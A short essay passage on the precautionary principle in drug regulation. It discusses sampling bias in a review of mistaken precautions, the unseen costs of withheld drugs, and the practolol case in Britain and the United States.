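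The review is good evidence that critics of precaution have been careless with their examples. Its count of 4 mistaken precautions in 88 cases does not give an error rate for precautions in general, because the cases came from lists of complaints and not from a sample of all restrictions. The four do not include the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, many of which biologists soon found unnecessary.

Lists of complaints are also likely to miss the most common kind of loss. A patient injured by a drug can sue, and a coroner can record a death the drug caused, but when someone dies because the drug they needed could not legally be sold, that is counted as an ordinary death from disease. A company that abandons a product because approval would cost too much may never tell anyone.

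Comparisons between countries occasionally show what was lost by delaying a new technology. In the 1970s the American pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By the mid-1970s, British doctors had found that practolol could also damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other drugs of the same type turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks without that damage, and the FDA approved the first of them for this purpose in 1981. The same American policy had protected patients from practolol and delayed their access to a safer drug by years.
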